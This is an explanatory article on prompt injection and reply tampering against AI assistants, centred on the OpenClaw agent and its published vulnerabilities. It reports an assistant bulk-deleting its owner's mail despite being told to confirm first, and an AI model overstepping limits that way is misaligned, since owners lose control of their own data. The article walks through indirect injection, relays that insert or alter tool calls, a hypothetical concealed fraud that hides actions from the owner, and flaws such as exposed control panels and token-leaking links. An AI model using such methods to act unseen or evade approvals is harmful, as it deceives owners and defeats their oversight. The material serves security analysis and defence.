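# Prompt injection and altered replies when an attacker reaches an AI assistant's control interface

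## What an assistant's control interface is and who is meant to use it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and act in several steps. An agent used as a personal assistant can read its owner's mail, browse the web, run commands on a computer and send messages in the owner's name. The owner is the person or organisation the assistant acts for, and operates it through a control interface, which may be a web page, an app or a plain network connection. Owners use this interface to give instructions, read replies, change settings and store access tokens, which are secret strings that let whoever holds them use a mail or chat service.

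An outsider who reaches this interface can interfere with both what the assistant receives and what it returns. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. Reply manipulation means hiding, changing or replacing the assistant's reply before the owner or the agent software receives it. Either can happen without looking odd to the owner. The harm depends a good deal on which tools the assistant has. An assistant that can only chat can still mislead its owner, while one with access to email could also forward the owner's mail.

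### OpenClaw and its control page

The main documented case is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that owners install on their own machines. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and has been OpenClaw since 29 January 2026. The commands in *Control UI (browser)*, an OpenClaw documentation page from 19 December 2025, begin with "clawdis", so it may have had another name.

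Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do many of the same things as OpenClaw, but OpenClaw, as Krebs on Security (2026) described it, also acts without waiting for a prompt and is most useful with access to everything its owner does online. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the security company Trend Micro, argues that the risks belong to agents in general and that OpenClaw's broad permissions and lasting memory amplify them. That seems right for the path a message takes, since any assistant with tools needs some version of that path, but findings about default settings and storage locations may not apply to other products.

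OpenClaw's central program is the gateway, which passes messages between the owner, the model, the chat services and the tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, and the web page, the desktop app and the command line all connect to it. By default it listens on an address that only programs on the same computer can reach.

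The gateway also serves the control page. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, an owner can use the page to chat, read old conversations, edit the configuration file, install skills (add-ons that give the assistant new instructions and abilities), schedule jobs, follow the logs live and decide which commands need approval. An optional terminal, off by default, opens an unrestricted command line on the gateway's computer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *TIL*, describes a screenshot of the page that he posted in February 2026. In it, the assistant is asked about its tools and lists several, among them reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. OpenSkyNet's *Dashboard*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, calls the page an "admin surface" and warns owners against exposing it publicly.

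### Who is meant to log in

The developers built the control interface for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* rules out sharing a gateway among people who might be hostile to one another, because under the default settings an agent running outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those of other users.

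Logging in normally requires a token or a password. A new browser or device also needs a one-time approval, which the gateway grants automatically to a browser running on the same computer as the gateway. A logged-in caller counts as a trusted operator across the whole gateway. Teams can give members narrower roles, but the developers describe these as guardrails for collaboration and do not claim that they isolate one user from another. In the default setup for a single operator, commands run on the host computer without an approval prompt, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for convenience. Security therefore depends almost entirely on the login and on the network settings that determine who can attempt to log in.

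The owner of a self-hosted assistant is responsible for those settings. The gateway runs on the owner's laptop, spare computer or rented server, and the credentials are stored on the same disk. With a hosted assistant, a company runs the gateway and the customer reaches it over the internet. Kilo's *OpenClaw Control UI* documents one such service, KiloClaw, whose customers get the same control page. Customers of a hosted service don't have to configure a server, but they must trust the company with their stored conversations and logins, and a fault at the company could affect many customers at once. OpenClaw's developers therefore tell anyone who hosts several customers to run a separate, isolated gateway for each.

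### One question, from the owner to the mailbox and back

Suppose the owner asks, "any mail from the bank?"

If the question comes through Telegram, software called a channel adapter receives it. The adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to and passes it to the gateway, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe. A question typed into the control page goes straight to the gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the gateway's computer already holds logins for the chat services, a configuration file that may contain access tokens and the lists of permitted senders, and a database for each agent with its credentials for the model provider.

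Next the agent software prepares the model's input. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to supply the history and the list of abilities each time. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists four components of the system prompt, the model's standing instructions: a base text, a short list of skills, context files and any settings for that particular run. The software also adds the earlier conversation, so the owner's five words are a small part of the input. The assistant's apparent memory is therefore stored text that the software sends to the model again, and anyone who can edit that text can change what the assistant appears to remember.

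The agent then sends the whole package, including the question, the standing instructions and the conversation so far, to the model provider, which is the company or local program that runs the model. Some owners send it through a relay (also called an API router), a service between the agent and the provider that can read and change the traffic it forwards.

The model returns either text for the owner or a tool call, which is a structured request that the agent software carries out. Here it would return a call to fetch mail. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. OpenClaw's agent software handles some tool calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and sends others through the gateway to a separate process that runs commands on the owner's machine. A mail tool logs in with a stored credential and returns a list of messages, each with a sender, subject and body.

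*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next, using an email agent as an example. The software adds the tool's result to the input and calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a final answer. The second call therefore also sends the provider the bank's letter and every other message the mail tool fetched.

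Finally, the gateway streams the answer to the owner's screen. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists storage as the last step of a run, and the stored transcript can contain private messages, pasted passwords, file contents and command output. The gateway's logs may hold summaries of tool activity, errors and web addresses. OpenClaw redacts secrets from logs and transcripts, and no setting turns this off. But redaction works by matching patterns, so it is better suited to access tokens than to private information in ordinary text, such as a letter about a mortgage. The developers advise owners to assume that anything in OpenClaw's data folder may be secret or private.

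Even in normal use, the control page shows an edited version of the stored conversation. It strips formatting tags and stray tool calls from the assistant's text, and it leaves out replies that consist only of a marker meaning there is nothing to report. The gateway shortens very long entries or replaces them with a placeholder before the page receives them. The OpenClaw documentation also describes a function that adds a note to the transcript in the assistant's name without running the model. Each of these has an ordinary purpose, but together they mean that an owner cannot tell from the screen whether the model wrote a given line or whether everything it wrote is shown.

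### Instructions and data in one stream of text

In most software, programmers can keep commands separate from the data they act on. A mail program can display a message containing the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. Choi and colleagues attribute the weakness of agents to the lack of any such enforced boundary. The model receives the standing instructions, the owner's question and the fetched mail as a single input, which it interprets probabilistically. Labels and punctuation mark where each part begins and ends, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently.

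This makes indirect prompt injection possible, which is prompt injection through content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Say a stranger has written to the owner, and the mail tool fetches the stranger's message along with the bank's. If the message contains an instruction to forward confidential mail, the model may treat it as though the owner had given it. Choi and colleagues put this in a formula. Write *I* for the instructions, *D* for the data and *A* for the attacker's text, and let ‖ mean that one text sits inside another. In slightly simplified form, the attack succeeds when

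LLM(*I*, *D* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, *D*)

The model produces almost the same output as it would if the attacker's text had been in its instructions from the start, even though the text arrived as data.

The data also has no firm internal boundaries. The mail service fills in some of the fields that a mail tool returns, such as the sender, but a stranger controls others, such as the body. Text in the body can imitate the layout of a separate message from a different sender, and a model may read it as one. A conventional parser, which reads structured data by fixed rules, would reject a sloppy imitation, but Choi and colleagues found that models often accept one, even after the tool has marked the punctuation as plain text. The owner's assistant might then faithfully answer the question about the bank by reporting a letter that the bank never sent.

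### Planted text and the owner's authority

Choi and colleagues consider an attacker who works remotely. He cannot edit the standing instructions or the owner's question, and the agent, its tools and the mail service all work as intended. He writes something and hopes that the agent fetches it and the model misreads it as an instruction. Defenders can filter what comes in or train the model to disregard instructions that appear in data.

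An attacker who has logged in to the control interface does not need to trick the model into treating data as instructions. His instructions arrive through the same channel as the owner's, so a defence that separates instructions from data will not catch them. OpenClaw's trust model has the same limitation, which its developers state openly. The gateway authenticates callers and then trusts them. The developers write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They accept a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability report only if it bypasses a policy, the login or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running tools).

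That remark also applies to people with partial access. A colleague who is allowed to message a shared assistant in Slack cannot access the control page or edit the configuration. But he can ask the assistant to use its tools, and if it can read sensitive files, he may be able to use it to read them too.

Planted text can also give an attacker something close to the owner's authority. OpenClaw gives some agents a tool for changing the gateway's own settings, with a guard meant to stop the model from changing dangerous ones. The guard relied on a list that the developers maintained by hand, and the list did not keep up as new settings were added, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. A model following instructions planted in an email, for example, could therefore change settings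 for running commands or forwarding credentials, and the changes would outlast the conversation. The flaw mattered only where the model had access to this tool, which was meant for owners.

### Where a message can change on the way

Attackers can alter messages at the control interface or gateway, at the relay to the model provider, or in the browser page or app that displays the reply.

The gateway is the most powerful of these. Questions, tool calls and replies all pass through it, whichever chat service the owner uses. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls the gateway can access every component it connects. An attacker can alter traffic there without breaking the program, because OpenClaw provides hooks, points where add-on code can run inside the gateway's processing. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that whoever controls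 an exposed interface can filter and rewrite what the owner reads.

A relay has a narrower view, but it receives the full input on every call and can return anything as the model's output, including tool calls. Encryption does not prevent this, because the owner's encrypted connection ends at the relay. The owner lacks response integrity, the assurance that the reply received is the one the model produced. Suwansathit and colleagues list the connection to the provider among ten places where an attacker can interact with OpenClaw, but their examples are faulty parsing and deceptive characters, not a dishonest intermediary. OpenClaw's developers have blocked one way of introducing a false provider. If the owner downloads a project folder with its own settings file, the gateway ignores any provider addresses or provider keys in that file.

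The browser page or app comes last, and code running there can change the words on the screen even when everything upstream has worked correctly. Browser extensions are the obvious route. According to the control page's troubleshooting notes, an extension with access to all pages can stop the control page from loading. Such an extension can also edit text. The stored transcript stays intact, so an owner who opened the same conversation on an unaffected phone would see the original reply. This comparison would not expose a relay that alters replies, because the gateway stores the altered reply as genuine and every screen shows it. It would also be little help against someone who controls the gateway and can change both the transcript and the display.

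## What follows from the design when an outsider holds the interface

Much of what an outsider could do from the gateway, a relay or the owner's browser follows from the path that messages take and from how each program acts on what it receives. Reasoning from the design can show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries it or how often it works.

In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) tell writers of internet standards to assume that an attacker controls nearly everything between two computers but has compromised neither of them. Under that assumption, encryption and authentication between the two computers provide most of the protection. The assumption fits an assistant badly because the gateway is one of the two computers, and the encrypted connections end there. Rescorla and Korver call protection "extraordinarily difficult"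 once an attacker has compromised one of the two computers, though they add that a good design can limit the damage.

### Insert, withhold, alter

Rescorla and Korver's guidelines list message insertion, deletion and modification among the common attacks, and the same operations cover what can happen to an assistant's messages. An attacker can insert a message that its apparent sender never wrote, withhold (delete) a message so that it never arrives, or alter a message's content and send it on. Alteration deserves its own name, even though it could be treated as withholding followed by insertion, because it lets an attacker use material he doesn't have. In the guidelines' example, an attacker who lacks the victim's credit card number waits for the victim to place an order, then swaps in his own delivery address. With an assistant, he might wait until the owner asks it to pay a builder, then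 change only the account number.

Each operation works in both directions. In traffic to the model, the attacker can insert an instruction in the owner's name or a false line in the earlier conversation. He can withhold the owner's order to stop, or remove one message from the mail a tool has fetched. He can also change the recipient in a request or a figure in a document the owner wants summarised. If he tampers with the mail or the document, the model may process the false input correctly. The owner then receives exactly what the model produced, so response integrity holds, but the answer is still wrong.

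The agent software handles the model's reply before it reaches the owner, and carries out any tool call in it. The attacker can insert a tool call that the model never produced, or a message in the assistant's voice asking the owner to log in again. He can withhold a warning or the assistant's statement that it has sent an email. He can also change a bank balance, a phone number or the name of the file that a command will delete.

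An attacker who withholds every reply will be discovered, because an owner who asks a question and hears nothing back will notice. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relay refusing to forward traffic causes a visible outage. But if the attacker withholds only a warning the owner wasn't expecting, the owner won't notice that it is missing.

What an attacker can do depends on his position. A relay can perform all three operations on traffic to and from the model, but not on traffic between the gateway and Telegram. Someone with only the owner's login can type instructions, but to withhold or alter messages in the owner's own conversations, he must first change how the gateway works, which he can do through the control page's settings and add-ons. Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, assumes this step when he says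 that an intruder controls the agent's "perception layer". The step looks easy in a default installation, though the owner could find the changed setting or unfamiliar add-on.

### A definition of successful tampering

Luo and colleagues give a formal definition for an agent that reaches its model through a relay. They write a reply as *r* = (*x*, *c*). Here *x* is the text that a person reads and *c* is the part that software executes, such as a tool call with its arguments. The function exec(*c*) stands for what happens when the agent software carries out *c*. A prime marks the version that arrives after tampering, so the model produced *r* and the agent received *r′* = (*x′*, *c′*). Finally, view(*r*) stands for everything the developer inspects afterwards, such as the transcript. Tampering succeeds when

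exec(*c′*) ≠ exec(*c*)  and  view(*r′*) ≈ view(*r*)

For the attack to work, the software must do something other than what the model asked for, and the person who checks afterwards must find roughly what they would have found anyway. Suppose the owner asks "any mail from the bank?" and the model returns a call to fetch mail. The relay adds a second call that forwards a private letter to a stranger. The software then does something the model didn't ask for, but if the owner looks only at the conversation, and the answer about the bank reads as it should, they see the same thing they would have seen without the change.

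This works because the agent software doesn't check that the model *S* really produced *c*, a condition Luo and colleagues write as auth<sub>S</sub>(*c*) = 1. That is a safe assumption on a direct connection, but not with a relay in between. The software computes exec(*c*) either way, so any *c′* in the right format runs exactly as a genuine one would. The format is the attacker's only constraint, and it prevents him from calling a tool that the agent doesn't have.

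In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) split the reply in the same way and distinguish replacing it from adding to it. They write the genuine reply as ⟨*r*<sup>txt</sup>, *r*<sup>act</sup>⟩, its text and its actions. A relay that replaces it delivers ⟨ε, *a*⁺⟩, where ε is an empty text and *a*⁺ is the attacker's tool call. A relay that adds to it delivers ⟨*r*<sup>txt</sup>, *r*<sup>act</sup> ‖ *a*⁺⟩, where ‖ means "followed by". The addition is harder to notice because all the model's own actions still happen and the explanation the owner reads is true, though it leaves out the attacker's tool call.

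Both works mainly concern coding agents, and the definition of Luo and colleagues leaves out some of what matters to the owner of a personal assistant. Suppose a relay deletes a fraud warning from the text and changes nothing else. The same actions run, so exec(*c′*) = exec(*c*), and the owner sees something quite different from what the model wrote. This tampering fails the definition on both counts, yet the attacker has what he wanted. The owner never sees *r* and can't compare *r′* with it, so the false text only has to be believable. The definition also misses requests altered on their way to the model, because the model really did produce the resulting tool call. The signing scheme that Luo and colleagues propose therefore covers requests as well as replies.

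The second half of the definition also depends on how much the owner sees. The same tampering can succeed against an owner who reads only the chat but fail against one who also opens the sent-mail folder.

Attackers who cannot alter replies in transit want the same two things. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only plant text in a database that the agent consults. He wants the agent to take an action that the user did not intend, and he wants the user to still receive the expected response. He needs the model to cooperate on both, by taking the action and then not mentioning it. An attacker who controls the replies can add the action and edit the text himself.

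### A withheld fraud alert

In this invented case, an attacker controls the gateway of an assistant that can read and send its owner's email. The attacker has made a payment with the owner's card, and the bank has emailed the owner to ask whether the payment is genuine.

| What happens | What the owner sees | Outside record to check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks, "any mail from the bank?" The mail tool fetches the alert, and the attacker removes it before the model receives the results (withhold, towards the model). | "Nothing from the bank today." | The inbox, opened in the mail service's own app |
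| The attacker adds a tool call that sends the bank a mail in the owner's name, confirming the payment (insert, towards the agent software). | Nothing | The sent-mail folder; the bank's copy of the mail |
| The bank replies that it has released the payment. The attacker removes this mail from the next set of results too (withhold, towards the model). | Nothing | The inbox; the bank statement |
| The owner asks, "have you sent any mail today?" The model looks in the sent-mail folder and reports the message to the bank. The attacker rewrites the answer (alter, towards the owner). | "No, I haven't sent anything." | The sent-mail folder |

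In the first row, the model gives a correct answer about the mail it received, which didn't include the alert. The attacker could have let the alert through and cut the sentence about it from the reply, but removing the alert earlier leaves him less to do later, because a model that never received it won't bring it up when the owner asks about something else. If he removes it before the gateway saves the tool's results, the stored conversation won't contain it either.

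The outcome in the second row depends on the bank. A careful bank would not release a payment based on an email alone, so the attacker would gain only time.

Concealing the fraud takes more work than committing it. The attacker sends the mail once, but must then catch every answer that relates to it, however the owner phrases the question. A program could filter the answers for him, but it would have to recognise every relevant sentence, and a single miss might expose the whole scheme.

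### Can the owner find out by asking?

The owner cannot find out by asking the assistant whether an attacker has interfered, because everything the owner knows about the assistant's conduct arrives through the interface, and the attacker controls what arrives. Whatever the owner asks, the attacker can supply the answer that an untouched assistant would have given. Asking the assistant to check again or to quote the original mail doesn't help, since the reply comes through the same interface.

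Confirmation prompts interrupt an action before it happens, but in OpenClaw they pass through the gateway. *Exec approvals*, a copy of a page from OpenClaw's documentation, says the gateway sends a request to the control page and the Mac app, showing the command, its arguments and the folder it will run in. The owner allows or denies it, and the gateway forwards an approved command to the machine that will run it. The owner can also have the prompts sent to a chat service and answer them there, but this isn't a separate channel because the gateway handles those messages too.

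An attacker could not get a command approved by withholding the prompt, because OpenClaw denies a request that nobody answers in time. He would have to insert an approval or show the owner a different command from the one waiting to run, and control of the gateway would let him do either. If he chose "always allow" in the owner's name, OpenClaw would add the command to a list of permitted ones. In their trust model, OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, not as a defence against this kind of attack, and they recommend sandboxing and separate machines wherever an owner needs a strong boundary.

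Against a relay, the argument is weaker. The gateway creates the prompt after the relay has passed on the reply, so the prompt shows the actual command about to run, and an attentive owner can refuse it. But the prompt cannot show whether the model asked for that command, and the relay can write a plausible reason for it into the accompanying text. Fu and colleagues make this point about user-side permission checks in general, which rely on the reply being the one the provider produced. Questions to the assistant do pass through the relay, so they are no more useful than before.

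An owner's orders travel the same route as questions and can also fail there. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched her OpenClaw assistant delete mail in bulk although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. No attacker was involved, but an owner whose order to stop never arrived would be in much the same position. If the gateway ran on a rented server, the owner could not reach the machine in person.

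The argument's weak point is its first premise. An assistant acts outside the chat through other companies' services, and those companies keep their own records, such as a sent-mail folder or a bank statement. These records are useful as long as the owner reads them without going through the assistant and the attacker cannot edit them.

The sent-mail folder may not be reliable evidence of what an assistant has done, because the assistant may be able to change it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who emails an assistant, asking it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant with permission to delete mail could also clear the sent-mail folder, though recipients would still have their copies. A bank statement is better evidence if the assistant can read the account but not change it.

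The model provider's usage records are a more doubtful check. Providers count the tokens, or small pieces of text, that each call uses, and an owner with an account at the provider can look up the totals. Luo and colleagues note that a relay which has the model rewrite the text around a tampered tool call roughly doubles the tokens used in that turn, and they suggest using token counts as an additional signal. But an attacker who inserts a finished tool call at the gateway, as in the second row of the table, makes no extra call to the model, so the provider's count doesn't rise. Many owners who use a relay also can't see the provider's records and have only the relay's own figures to check. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a typical relay issues its own credential to each customer, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, and records the usage itself.

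An owner can therefore discover the fraud in the example by checking these records, but not by asking the assistant about it. However, the records help only after the event, and people use an assistant partly so that they can stop reading their own inbox. An owner who checks every answer against the original loses most of the benefit of using one.

### Why the tools decide the harm

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, an agent that receives a tampered tool call executes it, and the harm depends on what the agent's tools can reach.

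If an assistant can only chat, the attacker can read the conversation and change the text but can't use the assistant to take other actions. Any further damage requires the owner to act on the altered text, but it can still be serious. For example, an owner who asks for the bank's fraud line and receives the attacker's number will call the attacker. Checking sent mail or bank statements before the call would not reveal that the number is false, but comparing it with the number printed on the bank card would.

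If the assistant can read files, an attacker with the owner's login can ask for last year's tax return and read it in the reply. Nothing on the disk changes, so the owner has few signs of the theft, and no later fix can make the document private again.

An intruder who can send messages can also harm other people, who have good reason to trust mail from the owner's address. O'Reilly described how intruders could impersonate the owner to contacts, add messages to ongoing conversations and move data out through the assistant's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. An intruder who can read the owner's mailbox may also be able to take over accounts on other services, because those services send their password resets there.

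Permission to run commands can include all of these. Unless the owner restricts it, a command can open any file the assistant's user account can open, use the network and read stored credentials. It can also rewrite the gateway's configuration, so an attacker who changes the settings may keep his access after losing the stolen login. OpenClaw's developers advise treating anyone who can change that configuration as a trusted operator. Nearly everything in this comparison applies to an OpenClaw assistant unless its owner restricts its permissions.

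Removing tools doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the credentials on the gateway's computer. O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured and exposed interface lets outsiders read the configuration file, which contains every credential the agent uses. Someone who has copied the token for a mail account can use it from their own computer, without the assistant's mail tool. Switching off that tool while leaving the token on the disk would stop a relay that can only issue tool calls, but not someone who already has the token.

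### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Programs were using their authority for the wrong person before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder, where it collected usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

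The compiler's authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the program, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Hardy and his colleagues first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. Under that design, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

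A malicious email can do to an assistant what that file name did to the compiler. A stranger has no right to send mail from the owner's account, but the assistant does, and the stranger's words reach the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix a deputy like Hardy's compiler but probably not a language model, because it has no boundary between instructions and data. Designers should therefore plan for the worst case, which he equates with giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

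The comparison with Hardy's compiler does not fit an attacker who has logged in as the owner, because he starts with the owner's access and the failure happened earlier, when the gateway accepted his login. Capabilities would not help much, since he could use any that the owner could.

A dishonest relay is closer to Hardy's case, except that the confused program is the agent software. It uses the owner's authority to carry out the relay's instructions because it cannot distinguish those instructions from the model's. A colleague who is allowed to message a shared assistant, and can therefore use tools through its authority, fits the case even better.

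These attackers also differ in how much they depend on the model. Planted text works only if the model follows it, and Willison says only that there is a "very good chance" of success, since a model does not respond the same way every time. An attacker who types into the control page as the owner has an easier task, although the model may still refuse a request that looks harmful, whoever makes it. An attacker who inserts a tool call after the model has finished does not need the model to comply. Luo and colleagues observe that safety training constrains what the model generates and has no effect on what someone substitutes later.

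Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for judging when planted text can lead to data theft. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The third condition, for Willison, covers any tool that can load an image from the web, and even a link that the owner might click. He advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three conditions together.

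An attacker with the owner's authority can give the agent instructions directly, so he no longer needs it to take in untrusted content. Keeping the assistant away from the web and from strangers' mail helps against planted text but does not stop him. He may not need a tool for external communication either, because someone who is logged in can read the data in the replies, and a relay receives it in the input to the model. Of Willison's three conditions, access to private data is therefore the only one whose removal would still prevent the theft. The rule does not cover other kinds of harm. An assistant with no private data but with permission to run commands could still delete the owner's work.

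## How outsiders reached the interface, according to vulnerability reports

An attacker needs access to an assistant before they can rewrite its messages. Starting in January 2026, security researchers reported a series of flaws in OpenClaw that gave outsiders this access. Most of the flaws came from wrong assumptions about who was at the other end of a connection or who had written a piece of text.

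### What O'Reilly saw and what he inferred

Jamieson O'Reilly published one of the first reports, *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), while OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. He had found hundreds of control interfaces on the public internet, many of them misconfigured or still running with development settings. Constantinescu (2026) pointed out in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* that these were live administrative panels that anyone who knew where to look could reach.

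MITRE, an American non-profit, lists O'Reilly's work as case AML.CS0048 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, he viewed configuration files through the control page and found credentials in plain text. They included keys for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack tokens, and links for adding a device to a Signal account. He also used the chat to ask an assistant to print the file containing its standing instructions, and it did. MITRE (2026) adds that prompting the assistant led to root access (full administrative rights) inside the container, the walled-off environment where it ran.

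According to the ATLAS case, he could also have used the tokens to copy whole conversation histories from the connected chat services, and he could have sent messages in the owner's name. Both inferences are reasonable, because the tokens let their holder act on those services. Fogel and Cohen (2026) also found in *Caught in the Wild* that a logged-in caller could ask the gateway for everything the owner had discussed with the assistant.

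Krebs on Security quotes him as saying that an intruder who controls the "perception layer" can change replies. That claim has less direct support, because MITRE's summary of what he did mentions credentials, chat prompts and root access, but no altered reply. It is still plausible, since someone with root access can usually change the programs running in the container, including the one that delivers replies. A researcher also has good reason not to test this on a stranger's assistant. His report is evidence that an intruder could get into position to alter replies, but much weaker evidence of how well the alteration would work or how long it would go unnoticed.

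"Hundreds" refers to the interfaces that outsiders could reach, of which O'Reilly confirmed that eight were completely open. In remarks to the journalist Connor Jones, quoted in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), he said that eight of the instances he had examined by hand had no authentication and gave full access to commands and configuration data. The others had varying levels of protection.

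An interface could be open in this way because the gateway, by default, let every caller in if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. This would do little harm if only the owner's computer could reach the gateway, but it left the assistant unprotected once the owner connected the gateway to the internet. According to Fogel and Cohen's reconstruction from the source code, the developers made authentication the default on 26 January 2026 and removed the option to run without it. Fogel and Cohen also found that the function for reading the configuration had never hidden the credentials in it. The developers had assumed that anyone who was logged in could be trusted with them.

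### Connections that only looked local

OpenClaw's developers assumed that only the owner would connect from the gateway's own computer, so they gave those connections special treatment. Two reports showed how an outsider's connection could pass as one of them.

The first involved reverse proxies, programs that accept connections from the internet and forward them to another program. Owners use them to reach their assistant while away from home. The proxy often runs on the same computer as the gateway, so the gateway recorded the proxy's local address as every visitor's. Outsiders could then bypass the login and get a new device approved automatically, according to the note that orlyjamie and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, attached to the repair, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*.

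O'Reilly had also reported this flaw, and the developers fixed it on 26 January, the same day they changed the default login setting. Proxies normally attach a header, a line of information about where the visitor connected from. The gateway now checks for such headers. If it finds one from a proxy the owner has not listed as trusted, it treats the connection as remote and logs a warning.

The second report, published a month later, described connections that actually started on the owner's computer. Code on a web page runs in the visitor's browser, on the visitor's own machine. Browsers restrict many of the requests this code can make to other addresses, but they do not block WebSocket connections, the type the gateway accepts. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), any website the owner visited could therefore connect to the gateway without the owner noticing. Oasis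 called the flaw ClawJacked.

The web page still needed the owner's password. The gateway limited how often remote callers could guess it, but exempted local connections and neither counted nor logged their failed attempts. In Oasis's laboratory, code on a web page made hundreds of guesses per second, enough to try a list of common passwords in under a second. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the owner. The attacker could then give the agent instructions, read its answers, view the configuration and logs, and list every other device connected to the gateway.

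Oasis carried out the whole attack, from an unrelated website to a conversation with the agent, with no visible sign on the screen. This is better evidence of a silent takeover than O'Reilly's report, although the researchers only talked to the agent and did not alter anything the owner read. Oasis overstates the reach of the flaw when it says that any website could take full control, because the gateway also accepts a long random token instead of a password, and an attacker could not guess one at a few hundred tries a second. Oasis also sells software for managing what agents may access, so it benefits from alarm about them. But the developers accepted the finding, rated it as high severity and had a fix ready within a day. According to The Hacker News (2026), the corrected version, 2026.2.25, was released on 26 February.

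The assumption about local connections turned up in other parts of the program as well:

- BlueBubbles links OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. The code that received its messages accepted any local connection without checking the password, so an outsider coming through a proxy could insert incoming messages, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an advisory from February.
- In March, GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) described a flaw affecting owners who had listed their trusted proxies. A caller could forge the header that states a visitor's origin and appear to be local, which weakened the login and the limit on guesses.
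- Before version 2026.5.18, another program on the gateway's computer could pose as the proxy and claim to be any user, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains. The developers added a setting that controls whether the gateway accepts such local claims, and left it off by default.

Suwansathit and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of repetition in their taxonomy of OpenClaw's flaws, published in March 2026 and revised in April. They found that OpenClaw checked trust separately in each layer, and often at each point in the code, with no single policy for the whole program. Fixing a flaw in one place therefore left the same assumption in the code elsewhere.

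### A login token sent to the wrong server

Another flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public register of vulnerabilities, let an attacker obtain the owner's access token without guessing anything. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives that number to ClawJacked, but the two are separate flaws, and the developers fixed them almost a month apart.

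The control page can connect to a gateway at any address, and it used to accept the address from the link that opened it. The developers had not considered that a stranger might write the link. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address and sent the stored token. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, an attacker only had to put his own server's address in a link and get the owner to click it. The attack worked only if the owner had already logged in to the control page.

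The token gave the attacker an operator's access to the gateway. Setting the gateway to accept only local connections did not prevent this, because the attacker could connect through the owner's browser, which was local. According to MITRE, the attacker could then turn off the confirmation prompts, leave the sandbox and run commands directly on the owner's computer, all within milliseconds of the click. Owners who relied on approving each command would not have been asked to approve these.

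The corrected version, 2026.1.29, asks the owner to confirm any new gateway address. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that this version came out on 30 January and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* says researchers at DepthFirst discovered the flaw. The US government's vulnerability database published its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), on 1 February, so owners had about two days to update before the flaw was on public record.

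Suwansathit and colleagues found a related mistake in the agent's own tools. By comparing the code before and after three separate repairs, they worked out how an attacker could have combined the flaws:

1. The code for outgoing messages accepted any gateway address that a caller supplied.
2. One of the agent's tools did the same, so a tool call could name the attacker's server as the gateway. The tool then sent the owner's token there while connecting.
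3. Someone with the token could log in as an operator and use a remote command to rewrite the list of programs that run without approval. The attacker could add his own program to that list.

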